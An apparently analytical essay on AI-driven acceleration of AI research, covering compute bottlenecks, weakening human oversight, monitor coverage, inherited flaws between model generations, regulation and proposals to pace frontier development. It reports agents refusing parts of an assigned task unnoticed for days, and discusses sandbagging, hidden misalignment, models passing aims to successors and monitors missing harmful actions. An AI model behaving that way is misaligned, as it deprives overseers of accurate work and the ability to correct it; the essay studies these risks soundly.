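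Researchers seem to think they could manage with less compute. In interviews for AI 2027, they estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. If labour and compute mattered equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, progress would slow by 68%. But in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, each AI researcher would have a 30th of the compute that a person has now and would think 30 times as fast. Compute would therefore fall 900-fold relative to the thinking done, far more than any cut the interviews covered.

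Past trends do not help much here, because labour and compute grew together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, an assumption that rules out a software intelligence explosion. The model fits the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, but so could a model in which the growing number of researchers drove more of the algorithmic progress.

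The same difficulty affects METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers would give the company a strong reason to buy them more compute. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

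METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate. If Karthik Tadepalli is right, AI labour has done less on its own than METR's figure implies, and progress would slow more if the supply of chips stopped growing. That may not happen soon, since METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia.

### Waiting for the next model

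A new method helps with research only once a model uses it, and training a frontier model can take months. If every generation needed a two-month training run, AI could produce at most six generations a year, however good the ideas were.

Developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Eth and Davidson give the example of methods that make training 30 times as efficient. A developer could use them to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time, rather than one with 30 times the effective compute in the same time. If each run took 75% as long as the one before, starting from two months, even an endless series of runs would fit into eight months. At 90%, the series would take 20 months.

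Any part of a gain that is used to shorten training cannot also make the model better. Davidson has estimated that the need to retrain would make the period between the first AI that can do all AI research and superhuman AI up to three times as long. Retraining is therefore more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than prevent one. But extending that period from six months to 18 could matter a great deal to safety researchers and governments.

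Some improvements, such as better instructions or a better harness, need no new training run. They would let AI systems that do research keep improving between model generations, though nobody knows how much they can help before the underlying model limits further gains.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Many new methods help little or not at all in small models but a lot in large ones. The best-known example is the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage grows with training compute, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on research into where algorithmic progress came from.

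This matters for r because developers have usually discovered a method at one scale and then used it at a much larger one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A method might save only 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times as large. Anyone who measures the gain after the larger run will credit the method with the full factor of four. With fixed compute, the developer would never have reached the scale at which the method produced that gain.

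Davidson accepts that this makes estimates of r too high but thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. He imagines a company that triples its training compute in a year. Its new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company tried the new methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5 times.

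Since r depends on the number of doublings, a drop from 3.3 doublings to 2.5 would lower r by about a quarter, still enough to take an estimate of 1.2 below 1. But Davidson and Houlden had already cut their estimate by more than 40%, from 3 to 1.7, to account for the fixed scale of hardware. If a quarter is closer to the truth, they cut it too much, and their final estimate should be about 1.6. Davidson's numbers are made up, so neither correction is reliable until a company publishes real ones.

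The same effect makes it harder to replace compute with labour. AI researchers limited to small experiments might reject a method that would work well in a full-size model, just as an early test of the transformer could have missed most of its advantage.

### What has driven progress so far

Anthropic gave some unusually direct evidence in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so fast in recent years that it accounted for most of the growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Outsiders had tended to assume higher figures. In early 2025, for example, Eth and Davidson estimated that the most powerful models were already close to that level.

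*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reported that Jared Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. But according to the article, he thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

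People who expect an explosion can point out that models kept improving quickly without enormous training runs. If better methods can produce such gains while people still direct the research, AI systems working only on methods might produce far larger ones. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic found those methods with a growing supply of chips for experiments, and that Kaplan himself stresses how much this supply matters. His figure also leaves out the compute used in experiments, and there may be thousands of them before a small final training run.

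The disclosure also doesn't rule out some large models. A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) established that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another participant noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, might not be among the "most" models it covers. Since Anthropic gave an upper limit and not the size of each run, its training compute could also have grown several times over during the year while staying below 10²⁶.

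Outside estimates of how fast methods have improved vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the scores of many models on a single scale, even when the models had taken different tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of ability halved roughly every four and a half months. An earlier study, also by Ho and colleagues, found growth of about threefold a year in pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

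*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, found a much faster rate of 16 to 60 times a year. It measured how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy methods that leaders have already tested and train on the output of stronger models. An AI that had to find improvements nobody had yet made would have neither advantage, so the sixfold figure is the better guide to an intelligence explosion.

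Even if the rate of improvement were known precisely, r would be uncertain, because it also depends on how fast research effort grew. If cumulative effort doubled every year, sixfold annual growth in efficiency would imply an r of about 2.6, and threefold growth about 1.6. If effort doubled every six months, the same rates would imply about 1.3 and 0.8. So a plausible change in how researchers count effort, or in which study they prefer, could move the estimate from well above 1 to below it. None of these figures accounts for the growth in experimental compute.

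It is also unclear how much finding better methods faster would speed up AI progress overall. Davidson and Houlden attributed half of recent AI progress to better methods, while *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, suggests 60% to 80%. If methods improved twice as fast and nothing else changed, total progress would be 50% faster on the first estimate and up to 80% faster on the second. Kaplan's statement supports the higher estimate, at least for recent Claude models.

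### Telling a feedback loop from a faster trend

AI progress can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Cotra argues that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she adds that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI must make researchers increasingly productive just to maintain the new pace. If a developer's models improved at twice their earlier rate in both 2026 and 2027, that would be a large speed-up but not an intelligence explosion.

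Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss in OpenAI's data had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. But larger training runs also lower the loss, and a single change in the rate cannot show whether the decline will keep speeding up.

To estimate r properly, outsiders would need three yearly figures from a developer over several years: the gain from new methods with training compute held constant, the growth in research labour, including work done by AI, and the growth in compute for experiments. Davidson asks companies to publish the first, which they could measure by training a small model with each year's methods at the previous year's scale. They could release all three as ratios to an earlier year, without describing their methods.

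Those series might still not separate the effects of labour and compute, since companies tend to increase both at once. A developer could separate them by randomly dividing similar research teams into four groups and giving one group ten times as many agents, another ten times as much compute, another both, and the last neither. If teams with only more agents improved their methods three times as fast as teams with neither, that would be about the result expected with an elasticity of 1 if both inputs matter equally, and it would favour Davidson and Houlden's forecast. If they improved less than twice as fast, while teams with both improved ten times as fast, compute would be the stronger limit, and AI researchers alone would be unlikely to set off an explosion.

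## Would oversight and law keep up?

Faster AI progress is harder to control only if the checks on it can't speed up too. Control could weaken in three ways, whether or not the gains compound. People may check a shrinking share of the work as agents do more of it. A model that helps build its successor may pass on its own flaws. Testers have less time to examine each model before the next one arrives. There is already evidence that people check less and that outside reviews come late, but the build-up of flaws over many generations of models is still a prediction.

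### People check less of the work

By default, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of these requests and that many eventually stop paying close attention. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. To measure attention, Anthropic would have to insert requests that a careful user would refuse and count the approvals. It responded by giving more of the decisions to classifiers, AI models that sort actions into safe and unsafe, so users have fewer requests to read but rely on another model to do the checking.

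By mid-2026, the rate at which Anthropic's own staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude in the middle of a task had fallen steadily for a year. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude's code works, and better models probably explain much of the decline. But the rate would also fall if staff were watching less closely.

As the amount of code grows, it is hard for people to keep reviewing it as closely. If an engineer read every line in 2024 and now has eight times as much code to review, reading at the same speed for the same number of hours would cover only one line in eight. Anthropic could require people to read everything, which would slow its research, or let Claude review more of Claude's code, which would leave people knowing less about it.

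Unexpected behaviour by AI agents has already gone unnoticed for days. Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The refusal seems to have done little harm, but until the review the people in charge believed the agents were doing the work they had refused.

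### What Anthropic's monitors catch

Anthropic published figures on its oversight of agents in September 2026. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on the company's most used internal platform alone. That month, automated monitors covered all agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

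Full coverage is reassuring because no agent on the monitored systems works unobserved, but the monitors may still miss harmful actions. The published figures fit both a monitor that misses most harmful actions and one that catches them all. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that blocked one in 50,000 would miss at least 80% of the harmful ones. If only one in 100,000 were harmful, the same monitor could catch them all, and half of its blocks would be false alarms.

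The most useful missing number is the share of known bad actions that the monitors catch. 박정환 notes that outsiders would need Anthropic to publish this rate and independent testers to try to get harmful actions past the monitors. Anthropic could publish the rate without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

Fifty human reviews a week is one for every 600 agents on that platform. This isn't necessarily bad, since banks also let software screen most payments and have people look at a few suspicious ones. It works as long as the software sends people the right cases, which is harder when nobody knows beforehand what a dangerous case looks like.

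Screening individual actions is also a poor way to catch bad decisions about research. An agent that chose a misleading test of a new model might write ordinary code, run an ordinary experiment and report the result accurately. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, adds that agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, so the person who gave the original instruction may know little about how the agents carried it out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

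### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A model can influence its successor by writing some of the training data, grading the successor's answers or writing the code that trains it. If a model that grades answers scores confident ones above correct ones, the next model will learn to sound confident, even if the grader has no hidden plan. It would be more dangerous if a model deliberately shaped its successor to share its aims.

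*Subliminal Learning* (2025) reports one form of inheritance between AI models in a laboratory experiment. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. Training each generation from scratch therefore gives a developer some protection against this effect, but it would not stop a biased grader from passing on its bias.

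The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic thinks rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers don't want, could compound over many generations of models under full self-improvement. The company said that whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in those conditions is "something we are least certain about". Nobody has seen misalignment compound this way in frontier models, because no model has yet built its successor alone.

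Whether flaws build up depends on what share of them the developer removes in each generation. Suppose each generation adds new errors to 0.1% of a model's behaviour, and testing then removes a fraction c of all the errors. After many generations, the error rate settles at 0.1% × (1 − c)/c. If testing removes half the errors, the rate settles at 0.1%. If it removes a tenth, the rate settles at 0.9%. If it removes none, the rate keeps growing, as in Clark's calculation. Even mediocre testing can therefore stop the build-up of errors it can detect, but errors it can't detect would continue to accumulate.

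Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. This reasoning is sensible while each model resembles the last. But if an earlier model had a flaw that nobody found, a new model with the same flaw would look just as safe. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Claude may well find mistakes that people missed, but it is also likely to share the blind spots of the Claude models being assessed.

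### Less time to test each model

Outside reviews of Anthropic's August report came months after the events it covered. The report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after that period ended, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, after 113 days. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were already in use. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, they improve as much in 97 days as they previously did in more than six months.

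Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the one-month gap before publication now seemed long, although it would have been fine a year earlier. He also described an unreleased model, which the report calls Model 2, that the public couldn't test. It scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, higher than Mythos Preview (54.8%) and Mythos 5 (50.3%).

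Brinsa argues that once models help build their successors, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its public disclosure. He thinks one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment is the day most Anthropic employees could first use a model. If every developer published this date for its own models, outsiders could measure how far the public record lags behind internal use.

Faster AI progress also makes tests obsolete sooner and leaves staff less time to build harder ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a cybersecurity blogger, reported that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

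This evidence concerns outside reviews and old tests, so it doesn't establish that developers now test each model less thoroughly before release. AI may let them run more tests in a given week. Problems can go unnoticed for reasons other than fast progress. The blogger also reported that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. But when models improve faster, a gap that lasts eleven months affects more capable systems.

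### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It considers severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour very unlikely. If a model behaves badly only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

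In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without being caught is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims.

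They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The version they read contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. Good alignment training might still protect people from a more capable model, although someone would have to check. Limited ability protects them only until the model improves. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research for a similar reason. Developers are working to remove the limits on which both judgments depend.

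The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic allowed some severe criticism to appear and removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. But METR judged the company's safeguards from the company's own description, without testing them.

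### Could AI speed up safety work too?

Automating AI research could also produce better ways to align and monitor AI. In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, agents did far better than two researchers, so they can already do some alignment research. If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, safety methods and dangerous abilities would arrive sooner but in the same order. The added danger would come from steps that didn't speed up, such as regulators reading the results or hospitals installing new defences.

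Safety research might even gain more than capability research because, according to Anthropic, it usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Suppose a developer gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips. If research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for capabilities, safety research becomes about 6.3 times as fast and capability research about 3.2 times as fast. These exponents are invented, but the argument is plausible wherever safety researchers lack people more than chips.

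On the other hand, models do best when a program can score their work, and much of alignment has no reliable score. A misaligned model could also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, on safety work. Anthropic separately considers the danger of "diffuse sandbagging" in its risk report. A model that underperformed slightly across many tasks might leave no single failure to find.

The outcome also depends on how much of its new capacity a company gives to safety. In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-led research, twice its share overall. If AI came to lead all the research and the 12% held, safety's overall share would double. The 12% might not hold, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down. These figures should be among the easier ones to check. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable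 inputs", according to Wheatley, and outsiders could use published definitions to sort a random sample of jobs into safety and capability work.

The evidence from cyberdefence is mixed too. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that finding vulnerabilities used to be the hard part, but defenders now struggle to fix them fast enough. AI has sped up the search, but until someone fixes a vulnerability, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

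OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly to work on alignment. The company admits that it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and it may hope that AI will help find a way. But this plan relies on AI before anyone knows how to ensure it can be trusted. Developers could reduce that problem by starting with work that people can verify, such as experiments that other teams can repeat. Deciding whether the next model is safe to build would be harder to delegate.

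### What the law requires inside a company

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

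The law neither limits how much research a company can automate nor requires an outside audit. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may learn about a problem that other researchers never hear of. Officials also depend on what the developer chooses to assess. Still, the legislature wrote these duties before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research, which is evidence that law doesn't always come too late.

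SB 53's definition of a frontier model may already be out of date. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. A developer remains covered if it has trained any model above the threshold, but its duties concerning internal use apply only to models that meet the definition. As methods improve, a company could automate much of its research with models below the threshold.

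Legislators could lower the threshold. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), a digest of policy news, describes former US congressman Brad Carson's argument that compute thresholds can serve as adjustable stand-ins for risk. He compares them with limits on uranium enrichment in nuclear treaties. The comparison is imperfect because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the physics of enrichment stays the same. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions annually, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

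New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law as amended, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a little over a year after signing. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, the tasks that models can complete would become more than eight times as long in that time.

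The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to assess the risk that people will lose control of a model, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act covers more of the models that Kaplan described.

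The EU's rules are less clear about models that stay inside a company. They apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the European market, and the Act's preamble excludes some purely internal uses that aren't essential to providing a product. Using a model to build a commercial successor might count as essential, or as ordinary research. Until regulators or courts decide, a developer could reasonably argue that its most capable research model falls outside the rules.

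### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The companies' frameworks define research automation more precisely than the laws do, but they set very different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the earlier rate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "Critical" threshold at a fully automated research process. Evidence of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose models improved three times as fast as before could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but still below OpenAI's.

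OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model at this level needs stronger security. If a model reached "Critical", the company would, under its framework, halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That would be a strong response, but it would come only after AI could do nearly all the research.

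Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It calls for tighter security as models reach these levels, and for a safety review before large-scale internal use and before public release. The framework doesn't define how much acceleration counts as substantial.

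Each company decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds, and can change them. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research automation after its February risk report and described the change in the August one. A revision may be justified, because a vague threshold is little use once a company nears it. But outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold that it keeps changing. They may also doubt the company's own assessment, as METR did with Anthropic's assessment of its July models.

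In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training without adequate safeguards, so crossing its threshold wouldn't automatically stop its research. Its main public obligation is to explain in a risk report why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Critics can examine this explanation, as METR has done in its reviews, but the decision remains with the company.

### Auditors by the end of the year

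National rules in the United States remain voluntary, and Chan and Huamani reported that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* reports that a Senate bill on frontier AI stalled in July over a dispute involving Anthropic and the powers of the Commerce Department. That month the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private inspectors and require their approval before a company could sell AI in a national market. The inspectors would first enforce a ban on models that recursively build or improve other models. That ban would need a careful definition, since every major developer already uses AI to help improve its models.

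The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply.

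Auditors could fill a gap, because SB 53 doesn't require them and METR has depended on invitations. Their value will depend on their access and independence. An auditor who can read only a company's risk report, or whose findings the company can redact, will face the same limits as METR. One who can plant misbehaviour to test the monitors could measure the detection rate, which is missing from Anthropic's figures. At least one signatory has asked for more than current law requires. In June, according to 박정환, Anthropic proposed legally requiring developers to involve outside evaluators and publish their results.

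The public measures have arrived over the same period as the largest reported changes in AI research:

| Date | Public measure | AI research at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Claude leads about 1% or less of Anthropic's research in February |
| August 2026 | EU regulators can begin fining developers of general-purpose models, under the AI Act's timetable | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research |
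| September 2026 | Six companies' White House accord | OpenAI announces its automated research intern |
| December 2026 to January 2027 | Auditors and safety teams due, RAISE Act takes effect, minimum standards due | METR has estimated that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before |

In the seven months between the first two rows, Claude's share of leading roles grew at least 26-fold, while California's definition of a frontier model stayed the same. Even if the companies hire auditors on time, the auditors will probably need several months to produce their first findings. Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which could happen before the first audit under the accord is complete.

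## Could the pace be slowed on purpose?

If auditors and lawmakers can't work faster, AI developers could slow down instead. Companies use the word "pacing" for deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance. A company can do this alone at any time, but it risks falling behind its rivals. A joint slowdown removes that risk only if each company can tell that the others have slowed down too. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading developers said they favoured slower progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training. By early December they had not agreed on a common limit.

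### Why self-improvement raises the cost of stopping

A company that pauses gives up more when progress is fast. At twice the old pace, a company that stops for six weeks gives up what used to be twelve weeks of progress. If gains compound, the company's loss also keeps growing after the pause ends. Suppose two companies are level, one stops for six weeks, and the pace of progress doubles every six months. The company that stopped stays six weeks behind, but a year later that six-week lag represents four times as much progress as it did at the start.

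This argument is weaker if rivals can copy each other, as they have so far, or if good ideas become too scarce for gains to compound. How much progress the company loses also depends on what it stops. If it halts training but keeps looking for better methods, it can use them when it restarts. It then loses less than six weeks of progress, but the pause also slows AI down by less than that.

More efficient training methods also make a training run easier to hide. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, about 5,400 chips could train an equally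 capable model a year later, and about 900 the year after that. Satellites that can spot a new data centre could not detect 900 chips being switched to training inside an existing one.

The usual reply is that advanced chips are still scarce and can be counted. The final training run may be small, but finding the methods behind it takes many experiments, so a secret project would need far more chips than that run alone. Few factories can make these chips, and governments could track who buys them, which would make it hard for an unknown developer to reach the frontier unnoticed. Tracking purchases would reveal less about a company that already owns enough chips to serve millions of customers, because it can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, test a model's safety or train its successor. Inspectors would also need to see what the chips were running.

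The more a lead is worth, the more a company gains by breaking an agreement in secret. Anthropic called this incentive "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Let G be the value of that lead, L the loss from getting caught, and p the chance of getting caught. A company gains on average by cheating if (1 − p) × G is more than p × L, or equivalently if p is below G/(G + L). If G equals L, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If G is ten times L, inspectors would have to catch about 91% of cheats.

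The formula leaves out how hard it would be to keep the secret. A large company would need many employees to stay silent, and over a thousand people at frontier developers have publicly asked for ways to slow AI down. Secrecy would be easier for a government project with a small, vetted staff.

### Requests for a way to slow down

In June, Anthropic published conditions for a pause that reflect these problems. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. If other leading developers paused verifiably, Anthropic expects that it would also slow down or pause.

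Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can check on each other, but notes that the inspection systems and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. AI is also harder to inspect than missiles, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one serving customers, whereas any banned missile is itself a violation. A company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which company was ahead.

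In July, employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It explains that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July and later reached 1,171.

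Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement does not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agrees, but who signed matters more. Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI, so some of the people who set the pace of AI development are asking for a way to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

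### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He thought progress would still seem fast after a slowdown.

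Three rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

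Those details include how much slower the companies would go, and none of the three replies gave a number. The companies also had political reasons to agree. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

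Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's argument that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. It was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could help it stay ahead. Amodei may still be right about the risks, but this is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit and check that companies keep to it.

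### China and the dare from David Sacks

Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China. Amodei had anticipated this objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because slowing down more would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

By this argument, a lead lets American companies slow down for a limited time without falling behind. If Chinese developers kept their present pace and American developers halved theirs, a nine-month lead would last 18 months, and the four-month lead in the analysis that the AI Futures Project cited in August would last eight. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down, which they might if they depend on copying American methods. Theft could end it at once, because anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers set in training, would have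 the model. A slowdown therefore depends partly on better security.

David Sacks, the former Trump official who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, also warned that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. But he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down anyway, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

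Sacks was right that companies were free to slow down, but refusing to do so alone would not have shown that Amodei was insincere. A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages, while rivals that keep going reduce the benefit. The dare is a better test of sincerity when applied to smaller steps, which a company can manage without an agreement.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei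 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months.

The delay does set Anthropic back, but possibly by much less than six weeks. 机器之心 reported that in November Anthropic already had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on AECI, the company's index of ability, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic could keep improving the unreleased model through reinforcement learning, and using it for research, while the next pretraining run waited. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the run would otherwise have started in November.

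### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

A six-week delay or a promise to slow down doesn't specify how capable a model may become. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss to specify that level, and published OpenAI's own figures to start the discussion. Perplexity, the same measurement on another scale, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

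OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is close to 2, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and today's methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable.

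Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

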